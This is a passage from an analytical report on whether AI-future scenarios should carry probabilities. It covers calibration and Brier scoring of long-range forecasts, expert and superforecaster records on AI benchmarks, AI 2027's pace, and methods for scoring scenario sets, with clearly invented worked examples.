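One objection to giving scenarios probabilities is that readers may act on them and change the outcome. Emissions in 2080, for example, depend on choices that people haven't made yet, and a government that sees a high probability of disaster may act to prevent it. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, argues that this matters for global emissions only if scenarios strongly influence their readers and those readers strongly influence emissions. The objection may be stronger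 for AI, because a handful of companies decide on the largest training runs, and their managers and investors follow AI forecasts closely.

Forecasters also have very little data from which to derive probabilities. Defenders of SRES said that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year climate forecast was accepted widely enough to pass the IPCC's review. Shorter forecasts have a poor record too. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making's *Methods to Address Uncertainty in Forecasting Future Values* (2013) reviews forecasts made between 1960 and 1980 of American energy use in 2000. Even those with fairly wide error bands missed the actual value.

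People also tend to make their ranges too narrow. In laboratory studies summarised by the Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making, people gave 98% ranges for quantities such as the length of the Panama Canal. The true value fell outside these ranges between 5% and 50% of the time, when it should have done so 2% of the time.

The remaining worry is that a published probability will lead people to plan for only one case. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, use Alfred North Whitehead's phrase "fallacy of misplaced concreteness" for the habit of treating any probability distribution as a true measure of what will happen. They add that decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose probabilities suit their values and priorities. For example, a department that dislikes spending money on security could easily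 pick the forecaster who expects slow progress.

### Why include them

Risk is usually calculated as likelihood times severity, and a scenario without a probability gives only the severity. Suppose that in one scenario AI-assisted attacks cost a country £20 billion, and a £300 million repair programme would prevent a quarter of the damage but be useless in any other future. If the scenario has a 1% chance, the programme saves £50 million on average and isn't worth its price. At 10%, it saves £500 million. The ministry needs to know whether the chance is above or below 6%, which it can't learn from a more detailed description of the attack.

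Decisions often depend on the tail of the distribution. Morgan (2010), in *Some Thoughts on Uncertainties, Scenarios, and Thinking about the Future*, gives the example of a port operator whose new piers will stand two metres above the water. Whether the best estimate of sea level rise is 0.3 or 0.5 metres makes little difference, but a 5% chance that the sea will make the piers useless could change the design.

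A team that includes a scenario in its set has already judged it likely enough to deserve people's time, even if the team assigns it no probability. When a scenario set has many different users, its developers usually know more than its readers about how likely its parts are. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes leaving out probabilities in that case as withholding information. Leaving them out also doesn't stop people from planning for a single case. RCP8.5 carried no probability, yet many researchers called it "business as usual".

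Supporters reply that a lack of data is a reason to widen the distribution, not to omit it. That is right in principle, although *Global-Change Scenarios* concedes that the range might become too wide to be useful. A 90% range for the 2030 time horizon that runs from two days to ten years of work would reflect the uncertainty accurately but wouldn't help the ministry much.

### Lines and regions

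Specifying what the probability applies to resolves part of the dispute. An SRES scenario gives exact figures for population, income, emissions and other variables for every decade. It is a single line through a space with many dimensions, and the probability that the world follows any exact line is zero. The Center for Climate and Energy Decision Making calls this the one strictly correct argument against assigning probabilities to the SRES scenarios but says that, as far as it knows, the SRES team never used it.

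But a region of that space can have a probability. People can reasonably estimate the chance that carbon emissions in 2100 will be above 30 billion tonnes, even though nobody can say how likely they are to be exactly that amount. They can likewise estimate the chance that the best AI model's 80% time horizon on software tasks will be between 100 and 1,000 hours at the end of 2029. Because that range has definite bounds, someone can later check whether the time horizon fell within them.

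A narrative rarely has such boundaries. The UK's scenarios use only levels 1, 3 and 5 of the capability scale, so a forecaster asked for the probability of "slowdown" would have to decide where on the scale it ends. *Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario set mainly projects one or two quantities, and weakest when it consists of complex stories. It also notes that most users of SRES took the emissions figures and ignored the stories, so the developers may have had a duty to say more about how likely those figures were.

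For a modular AI framework, this means that bands of compute and capability should carry probabilities but whole storylines probably shouldn't. Climate researchers still disagreed nearly twenty years after Schneider's article, when *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (Lawrence, 2020) opposed probabilities for climate risk assessment.

### Detail makes a story convincing and less likely

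By the conjunction rule, adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable. The probability that AI automates most programming by 2028 and a foreign government steals the model that does it can't be higher than the probability that AI automates most programming by 2028. Readers often feel that added detail makes a story more likely, because people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can imagine it, and a good story makes it easy to imagine.

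Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this to energy and climate scenarios in 2008. As Morgan summarises their argument, extra detail makes a storyline seem more probable to most people and makes it harder for them to think of other ways of reaching the same outcome. Morgan and Keith think detailed storylines often narrow people's view of the future, which scenario planners hope to broaden. Morgan also quotes a supporter of scenarios who recommends them as a way to raise a group's expectation that an event will occur, and Morgan finds this very troubling.

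The probability of a scenario falls faster than most people expect as steps are added. If a scenario has ten independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Real steps affect each other, so the correct calculation multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, then by the chance of the third given the first two, and so on. Each step below has an 80% chance when considered on its own:

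| How the ten steps are related | Chance that all ten happen |
|---|---|
| They are independent | 11% |
| They share a common cause | 45% |
| After the first, each is 95% likely given those before it | 50% |
| They all happen or none does | 80% |

The second row assumes a 75% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each step is 95% likely, and a 25% chance that it is slow, in which case each is 35% likely. Each step is still 80% likely on average, but the steps now tend to succeed or fail together, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the probability of the story by a factor of four.

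Dependence between steps can also make a story less likely. Suppose step six is a large AI-assisted attack and step seven is that governments leave training unrestricted. If the attack cuts the chance of step seven from 80% to 40% and the other steps are independent, the probability of the whole story falls from 11% to about 5%. An author who considers each step separately will miss this.

An outcome can be likely even when a particular story leading to it is unlikely. If the ten-step story has an 11% chance and five other, non-overlapping routes to the same outcome have 8% each, the outcome has a 51% chance. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps and concludes that the outcome is unlikely has not counted the other routes. A reader who finds the story vivid and considers nothing else makes nearly the same mistake.

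### AI 2027 as a single storyline

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a good case for testing this. The UK and OECD sets each cover several futures, but *AI 2027* follows one storyline, almost month by month, until it splits into two endings near the close. In it, a fictional American company automates its own programming in early 2027, China steals one of its models, and AI systems far beyond human ability exist by the end of the year.

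AI 2027 follows a single timeline, but its authors believed a much wider range was possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, considered 2027 the most likely single year for the decisive advances, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication, and several co-authors had later medians. One of them, Scott Alexander, suggested at the launch that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

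The most likely year and the median can differ. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026 or earlier, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 45% to later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, though it has an 80% chance of being wrong, and the median is 2029. By Alexander's description, the chance of progress at least as fast as in the story was about 20%. The chance of that progress together with the theft, the politics and the rest of the plot must be lower, probably much lower.

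The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic, raised the conjunction problem that *AI 2027* combines many uncertain developments, so the whole story is very unlikely. His objection is plainly correct if the scenario is read as a forecast. It is less damaging to the broader claim that AI might transform the world within a few years, which doesn't depend on the theft or most of the politics. Many of the technical steps also have the same cause, automated AI research, so they are far from independent. But if automated research disappoints, almost all of the second half of the story fails at once.

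The AI Futures Project defends the scenario format by arguing that writing out a complete picture exposes questions and connections that an abstract forecast misses, much as armed forces learn from war games about Taiwan. It also invited other people to write competing scenarios, which is close to the remedy implied by Morgan and Keith's argument. Still, AI 2027 has the date in its title and the distributions in supporting material, so most readers will remember the date. A short table of the project's probabilities at the top of the scenario would have been easy to add.

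### What current publishers do

The Government Office for Science says that estimating the likelihood of its five scenarios is outside the scope of its work. Assigning probabilities would also be difficult because, according to the Office, the scenarios aren't mutually exclusive and the world could move from one to another, so the probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. The Office does judge likelihood in its key findings, where it writes that AI systems "will likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030. It is apparently willing to judge the likelihood of a single development but not of a whole scenario, which is a sensible distinction.

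The OECD calls all four of its classes of progress plausible, but one reader may take "plausible" to mean 5% and another 30%. In the earlier example, the repair programme is well worth its cost at 30% but a waste of money at 5%.

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and more time on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and poorly prepared for. They compare AI with a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001, events that governments plan for fully even if they consider them unlikely. They also warn against planning around comfortable futures that only seem probable.

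Scenarios without probabilities work well for contingency plans, which are cheap to write and can be set aside until needed. They work less well when a government has to choose between two expensive programmes, because it has to compare how much each scenario matters, which depends partly on its likelihood.

### Probabilities inside a scenario

One compromise is to leave the scenario without a probability and forecast what would happen if it came true. Climate researchers do this routinely. Hausfather estimates around a 60% chance of passing 4 °C by 2150 under the High emissions scenario, and this estimate doesn't depend on how likely that scenario is.

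For the ministry, a pair of conditional forecasts might look like this (the figures are invented):

- If anyone can download near-best models by the end of 2028, there is a 40% chance that AI-assisted attacks cost the country more than £5 billion in 2030.
- If not, the chance is 15%.

Users can then add their own probability for the condition. Someone who gives open models a 20% chance gets an overall probability of 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 15% = 20%. Someone who gives them 70% gets about 33%. The two can see that they disagree about access to models, not about how much damage attackers could do.

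Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask more questions of this kind, such as how a capability trajectory would change under different investment or diplomatic choices.

A conditional forecast does not necessarily show the effect of a decision. Suppose forecasters expect more cyber damage in futures where governments restrict open models. They may think restrictions cause damage, but more likely they expect governments to impose restrictions after a serious attack. A ministry deciding whether to restrict open models needs a forecast of what would happen if it did so now, for reasons unrelated to an attack.

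### Choosing a policy without agreed odds

Robust decision making is stress-testing on a much larger scale. Lempert and colleagues, including one of the leaders of SRES, describe a method in which analysts generate many plausible futures by computer and test each policy in all of them. The analysts look for policies that do well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, find the futures in which those policies fail, and look for cheap ways to hedge against those failures.

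A small version fits in a table. These are invented total costs to the country, in billions of pounds, including both the policy and the damage from attacks:

| Policy | Only a few companies hold the best models | Anyone can download near-best models | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vet users of the best models | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| Repair hospital and council systems | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Do half of each | 4 | 7 | 1 |

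A policy's regret is how much more it costs than the best policy for the same future. Vetting is the cheapest choice in the first future, but in the second it costs £6 billion more than repairs. Doing half of each is not the best choice in either future, but it costs at most £1 billion more than the best. If the country can't bear a cost above £8 billion, it can't rely on vetting alone, however likely each future is.

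The last step uses probabilities. If p is the chance that anyone can download near-best models, the expected costs are 3 + 9p for vetting, 5 + p for repairs and 4 + 3p for a mixture of half of each. Vetting is cheapest when p is below about 17%, repairs are cheapest when it is above 50%, and the mixture is cheapest in between. Someone who puts p at 25% and someone who puts it at 45% can therefore agree on the mixture. Lempert and colleagues similarly calculated how likely severe damage and high climate variability would have to be before a government should abandon their robust climate policy strategy for another.

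Lempert and colleagues admit that the method also has subjective parts. Analysts choose the models, the ranges of the inputs and the policies to compare, and a policy may look robust only because nobody tested a future in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues also think that ordinary prediction is probably more useful when scientists can set firm limits on the problem or when there are few ways to hedge.

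Picking the policy with the smallest regret also gives an extremely unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. If an analyst added a third column in which half-measures fail disastrously, the mixture would no longer have the smallest regret, even if that future had a one-in-a-million chance. The analyst therefore has to decide first which futures are too unlikely to include, and that requires at least a rough judgement of probability.

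## How well calibrated long-range AI forecasts are

A ministry that wants even a rough probability for an AI future should first check how often its source has been right. Forecasters have a 25-year record on a few questions in world politics, but most scored AI forecasts looked about three years ahead or less. AI usually improved faster than the AI forecasters expected, though more slowly than in at least one well-known scenario.

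### Calibration and the Brier score

To check calibration, an analyst sorts a forecaster's predictions by stated probability and compares each group with what happened. The Brier score measures accuracy one forecast at a time:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50%.

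These 30 forecasts are invented:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Observed share | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 0.17 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 0.22 |
| All | 30 | 17 | 57% | 0.21 |

The forecaster is well calibrated at 60% and slightly overconfident at 90% and 20%. The overall score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

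- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed share, here 0.007.
- Uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the share of all the events that happened. It is 0.246 here, and it depends only on the questions.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed share and the overall share, here 0.042. It rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones.

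Someone who answered 57% to all 30 questions would have perfect calibration but no resolution. Their score of 0.246 would be worse than that of the forecaster in the table, and their answers would not help a ministry decide which of several futures deserves more money.

### Twenty forecasts are too few

Suppose a forecaster makes 20 independent predictions at 80% each. If the forecaster is well calibrated, 16 should come true, give or take about 1.8 (the standard deviation, √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2)). If the true rate is only 65%, the expected number is 13, give or take 2.1, so the two ranges overlap.

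Suppose a forecaster makes 20 independent predictions at 80% confidence, and an analyst calls the forecaster overconfident if 12 or fewer come true. A well-calibrated forecaster would fail this test only 3% of the time, but one whose predictions come true 65% of the time would still pass it 60% of the time. To catch that overconfident forecaster 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a well-calibrated one, the analyst would need about 50 independent predictions.

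AI forecasts are rarely independent. Twenty predictions about AI in 2030 might all depend on whether chips stay plentiful and whether training methods keep improving. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, twenty forecasts provide about as much information as four independent ones. The expected number that come true is 16, with a standard deviation of 3.9, so even 12 would be unremarkable. Adding questions about the same year doesn't help much, because at this correlation any number of forecasts is equivalent to at most five independent ones. Forecasters need questions on different subjects or, better, different periods.

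### Borders and nuclear weapons over 25 years

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few sets of forecasts at this range that have been scored. The researchers asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of about 20 countries was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. All the forecasts could be scored by 2022.

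People counted as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject. The last column shows the score for always predicting the share of cases that actually changed, which nobody could have known beforehand.

| Subject and years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | Always the true base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
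| Nuclear weapons, 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Both groups clearly knew something about the distant future. For countries that went nuclear within 25 years, experts had given an average probability of 72% and non-experts 52%. For countries that didn't, the averages were 9% and 13%. The experts' advantage came almost entirely from resolution (0.046 against 0.023), because they were better at picking out which countries would go nuclear. Calibration errors were nearly the same, at 0.002 for experts and 0.003 for non-experts.

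Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, and their errors grew about 2.5 times as fast with time. Combining people's forecasts improved accuracy for both subjects, most of all at 25 years.

This is encouraging for long-range forecasting, but it is weak evidence about AI forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, where between 5% and 25% of cases change in 25 years. Only three countries in the nuclear set (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed status, so the experts' success depends heavily on those three. Participants also spent only about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the small samples and describe the study mainly as a way to start a conversation about better ones.

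They found that people tend to underestimate how fast risk accumulates. With a constant risk f per period, the chance of at least one event in T periods is 1 − (1 − f)^T, so a 20% risk over five years becomes 36% over ten and 67% over 25. Most participants whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates by too little. If AI attackers become more capable each year, the risk per period also rises, and a forecaster who makes the same mistake will underestimate the total by even more.

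In 1997 the nuclear experts on average put the chance of a nuclear war within ten years at 5%, and the non-experts put it at 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war, but they would have scored worse if there had been one, at 0.85 against 0.73. For extreme risks, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event given probability f happens. After a catastrophe, a 1% forecast and a 10% forecast have similar Brier scores (0.98 and 0.81), but the 1% forecast's logarithmic score is twice as bad (4.6 against 2.3). This gives forecasters a good reason not to round small risks down to zero.

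### What forecasters in 2022 expected of AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, and specialists in AI and other fields. They answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probabilities that participants assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

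| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (school to postgraduate exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each of these four results counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the specialists' is 0.58. Both are far worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time.

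How strongly these results count against the forecasters depends on how closely the four results are related. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four happened. But if they had a common cause, such as a general improvement in how companies train language models, the chance could be as high as about 1 in 43. For the specialists, the chance is 1 in 500 if the results were independent and up to 1 in 12 if they had a common cause. The figures for a common cause are probably nearer the truth because much the same models were tested each time, so the forecasters' underestimate of AI progress may reflect one large mistake rather than four.

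An earlier group of forecasters also underestimated progress. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reviews forecasts for MATH and MMLU that its author had commissioned. The first year's results were in the far upper tail of the forecasters' distributions, and experts the author spoke to had expected slower progress too. The tournament also included both benchmarks, so this adds less new evidence than it seems to.

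Participants also estimated some inputs to compute trajectories. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6–11% a year and experts by 6–20%, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34–91%. Over five years, the top of the superforecasters' range gives a 1.7-fold increase and the top of Epoch AI's gives a 26-fold increase. A framework would project very different models for 2030 depending on whose spending figures it used.

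The tournament's participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from specialists. Simply assuming that technology always arrives earlier than forecast would therefore not correct the participants' errors.

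Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Both did much better than members of the public, but the average individual didn't beat assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Those assumptions did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast of all participants was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was still no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

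### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month. Because it repeats some questions and asks about the near future, it should eventually produce a much better record of forecast accuracy than one-off surveys.

Early results suggest that many forecasters are still underestimating AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, was 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has scored 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable, but the Institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

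A median can also hide a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. An analyst who collects only central estimates therefore misses about half the variance. If the distributions are roughly normal, the resulting range is about 30% too narrow (1 − √½). Scenario developers should ask each expert for a low and a high value as well as a best guess.

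For the eighth round in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked about progress on METR's time horizon and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The time-horizon forecasts should be among the first anyone can check, if METR adds enough long tasks to measure the best models.

The AGI question will take much longer to resolve. The median expert chose 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. AGI here means a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

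### Surveys whose dates keep moving

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers about when machines will outperform people. Sarma and colleagues report how much the median answers changed in a single year:

| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform people at every task | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 | 48 years earlier |

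ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so researchers had a good reason to update. But forecasters who make full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next. If they expect to choose an earlier date next year, they should choose it now. In the first half of the 2020s, estimates from surveys, prediction markets and compute models all shifted to earlier dates, which suggests that many forecasters were adjusting too slowly. But the groups read each other's work, so they may all have been reacting to the same surprising results.

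More recently, some forecast dates have moved later. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates for general AI on Metaculus, a website that keeps a public record of people's forecasts, had shrunk from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025. In July 2026, the site's date for the first general AI system was October 2032, somewhat later than the 2025 estimate implied. Forecasters should sometimes revise in both directions, so the reversal doesn't show that they forecast badly. But a ministry that had extrapolated the earlier shifts would have ended up with dates that were too early by the site's own later estimate.

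Wording questions about the same milestone differently changed survey answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as the shift from 2060 to 2047 between surveys a year apart. A researcher comparing two surveys therefore has to check that the questions were identical before treating a difference in answers as a change in expectations.

Participants in the LEAP survey read three scenarios for 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and estimated what percentage of the panel would later choose each one as the best match for actual progress. The Institute first reported these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* argues that the share of panellists expected to choose a scenario is different from the scenario's probability. One participant might be sure that 23% of panellists will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance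 that everyone will. Both would answer 23%, but the first may be certain that rapid progress won't happen. The Institute has since corrected the wording of its report.

The surveys can't yet show whether AI researchers are well calibrated about these dates because, as Sarma and colleagues at RAND stress, the milestones haven't arrived. Older predictions can't show this either, since most were informal and had vague targets. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 AI timeline predictions in which experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts and those of earlier predictions that had already failed.

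### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* made predictions about the months after its publication that were specific enough to grade. The AI Futures Project graded its own work and estimated that actual progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. It later raised this estimate to about 75%.

If the same ratio held all the way through, it would delay the main events like this, counting from publication in April 2025:

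| Event | In the scenario | At 75% of the pace | At 65% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company automates its programming | March 2027 | November 2027 | March 2028 |
| AI far beyond human ability | December 2027 | November 2028 | May 2029 |

If a scenario was too fast by a quarter or a third in its first year and that ratio stayed constant, both events would still happen before 2030. But the ratio probably won't stay constant, because AI research speeds itself up in the later part of the scenario, and the grades come from a period when that effect was small. If the feedback turns out weaker than the scenario assumes, the delay could be many years, and a good grade for 2025 wouldn't have indicated this.

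The authors are also grading their own predictions, and a single percentage depends on which predictions they count and how they weight them. The change from 65% to 75% is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

The grade isn't evidence of bad calibration. If the story was an 80th-percentile case for speed, as Scott Alexander suggested, real progress should turn out slower about 80% of the time, so readers should have expected a grade of 65% or 75%. Judging the group's calibration would require scoring the probability distributions behind the story across many questions.

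### Errors of direction, speed and spread

An average score doesn't show what kind of mistake forecasters made. Scenario developers need to know this because each kind has a different remedy.

Forecasts of AI capability have rarely been wrong about the direction of change. In 2022, for example, nearly everyone expected benchmark scores to rise. Errors of direction may be more common in forecasts of deployment, where a law or an accident can reverse a trend. Scenario developers can't correct these errors by adjusting a growth rate and need to write a different storyline.

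The most common error in past AI forecasts is misjudging the speed of progress. The tournament's participants predicted progress in mathematics that was too slow, LEAP's participants did the same for programming, and *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast. Shifting the predicted trajectory earlier or later can correct these errors, but the right direction depends on the forecast. Shifting every AI forecast earlier would have improved the superforecasters' 2022 predictions and made those in *AI 2027* worse.

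An error of spread is a forecast range that is too narrow or has too little probability in its tails. The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad result was at least partly an error of spread. With the same best guess and a wider range, they might have given a gold medal by 2025 a 15% chance, which would have improved their Brier score on the question from 0.95 to 0.72.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10–15 years, and Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, also from the institute, supports Cowen's forecast, although the margins of error overlap and more questions have yet to resolve. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) disputes that the matter is settled, because professional forecasters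 still outperform individual AI systems on Metaculus. Silver's forecast already looks too slow, even if Cowen's was slightly early.

### Does short-range accuracy carry over to ten years?

Forecasts for 2036 can't be scored yet, so the obvious way to choose a forecaster is by accuracy on recent questions. Tetlock and colleagues offer some support for this approach. Nuclear experts were more accurate than other people at both five and 25 years. On questions about borders, experts had no advantage at five years or later. Skill seems to last when it comes from knowledge of a subject in which the causes of events stay the same.

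In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of risks by 2100. A ministry that consulted only the most accurate quarter of participants therefore wouldn't have learned whether to worry more or less about those risks. This doesn't prove that accurate people are bad at long-range forecasting, because nobody knows the right answers for 2100.

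A ten-year AI forecast also requires a view on whether AI will automate research, whether investors will keep funding AI, and how governments will react. For next year's benchmark score, a good forecaster can rely on the trend and companies' announcements. Sarma and colleagues add that AI researchers know the subject but have little practice at forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and there is no evidence on how to weight the two groups' forecasts.

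The tournament's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, and specialists gave 9%. These results will test forecasts made about eight years ahead, but because they all cover the same eight years, they may count as only a few independent observations.

Older forecasts could provide a longer record, but many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* collects some fairly precise ones. For example, a 1980 prediction that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 was only about 4% too high. Open Philanthropy also points out that the data needed to check a forecast may be secret, unreliable or no longer collected decades later. If a framework's forecasts are to be scored in 2036, they should therefore use measures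 that some public body is likely to keep publishing.

Some AI forecasts have also been accurate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the textbook authors Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake the best human players in 1997. But they published the prediction in 1995, only two years ahead, and chess has an unusually good measure of skill.

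A forecast can also be accurate because people acted on it. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, but it held for so long partly because the semiconductor industry coordinated its plans around it and companies worked to keep up. If AI developers treat a time-horizon trend as a target in the same way, the trend may look like a good forecast for as long as they can afford to meet it.

For now, short-range records are mostly useful for ruling out forecasters, because someone who is badly overconfident about next year probably won't be well calibrated about 2036. Even a forecaster who does well on next year still needs to publish a wide range for 2036. A ministry is probably better off with the median of many forecasters than with any one of them.

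### Scoring a scenario set without probabilities

Specialists surveyed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated how to validate forecasts that have only partly resolved among the highest-priority research topics. Scenario sets pose the same problem, and most are harder to validate because they have no probabilities. They can still be checked in two ways before their final date.

The simplest way to check the calibration of a set of scenarios is to see whether outcomes fall within its range. When the set is published, an analyst records the lowest and highest values it gives for each measurable quantity in each year, such as the size of the largest training run or the share of firms using AI. Later, the analyst counts how many of the actual values fell within those ranges.

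A very wide set of scenarios will always contain the outcome, so a count of how often outcomes fall within the range has to be reported with the range's width. Suppose one set has time horizons of 100 to 400 hours for a certain year, another has 10 to 10,000 hours, and the result is 500. Only the second set contains the result, but the first would have served most planners better. A fair test compares a scenario set with a simple trend line that has an equally wide band around it. Individual forecasters in the tournament couldn't beat such simple rules, and a scenario set may not either. If it can't, its numbers have added nothing, though its stories may still be useful.

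Outcomes can also fall within the range on every axis and still match no scenario. For example, no scenario in the UK's 2026 set combines high capability with low adoption. If that combination occurred, an analyst who checked each axis separately would count both outcomes as correctly forecast.

The slowest scenario in a set needs as much attention as the fastest. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* (2025) criticises LEAP's three scenarios for 2030 because even the slowest describes something close to AGI. If real progress is slower than that, panellists choosing the best match will still have to pick "slow", and the scenarios will appear to have covered the outcome. Adding a "slower than all of these" option would prevent this.

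The other check is whether a scenario's early indicators appear in the expected order. Take an invented storyline about cyberattacks with five indicators:

| Indicator | Expected order | Actual order |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents regularly find unknown flaws in common software | 1 | 1 |
| A downloadable model can do the same | 2 | 3 |
| Criminals use AI agents in a large attack | 3 | 2 |
| Insurers stop covering such attacks | 4 | 5 |
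| An attack closes a hospital for a week | 5 | 4 |

Five indicators form ten pairs, and eight of the pairs came in the expected order. A random order would do at least as well about 12% of the time. Nine or more correct pairs would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and all ten less than 1%. The analyst should leave out pairs whose order is inevitable, such as a model reaching a 10-hour time horizon before a 100-hour one, because every storyline would have them in the right order.

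Checking the order of events is a useful complement to checking dates, because a scenario like *AI 2027* could have the sequence right and the pace wrong. In that case, its dates would only need to be moved later. But if the hospital attack comes before any of the technical indicators, the storyline has the causes wrong, and changing the dates won't fix it.

Either check works only if the publisher sets the ranges and indicators in advance, and preferably outsiders should grade the results. A team that chooses its indicators afterwards can nearly always find five that happened in the predicted order.

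## Whether shared scenarios give risk analyses common inputs

A scenario set can make risk analyses easier to compare even if its forecasts are poor, because the analyses start from the same numbers. The OECD and the UK government both offer their scenarios as a baseline for further analysis, but there is little published evidence that risk analysts have used either set in their calculations.

### What has to match

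Two studies can cite the same scenario and still use different inputs. At least five things have to match:

- Variables. One team may estimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and another the chance that a month-long campaign does.
- Units. A time horizon needs a success rate, and a loss needs a currency and a price year.
- Dates. If time horizons double every seven months, January and December 2030 differ by a factor of about three.
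- Policy assumptions. If a scenario already includes restrictions on open-weight models, a study based on it will find that new restrictions achieve very little.
- Version. The two editions of the UK set define the capability axis slightly differently, so their scores don't measure quite the same thing.

### Six losses from one table

In this invented example, AI capability determines how often an attack succeeds, and the deployment storyline determines how many attempts criminals make each year. Each success costs $10 million. The cells show the expected loss per year.

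| Capability | Chance of success | 100 attempts a year | 400 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | $20 million | $80 million |
| Middle | 5% | $50 million | $200 million |
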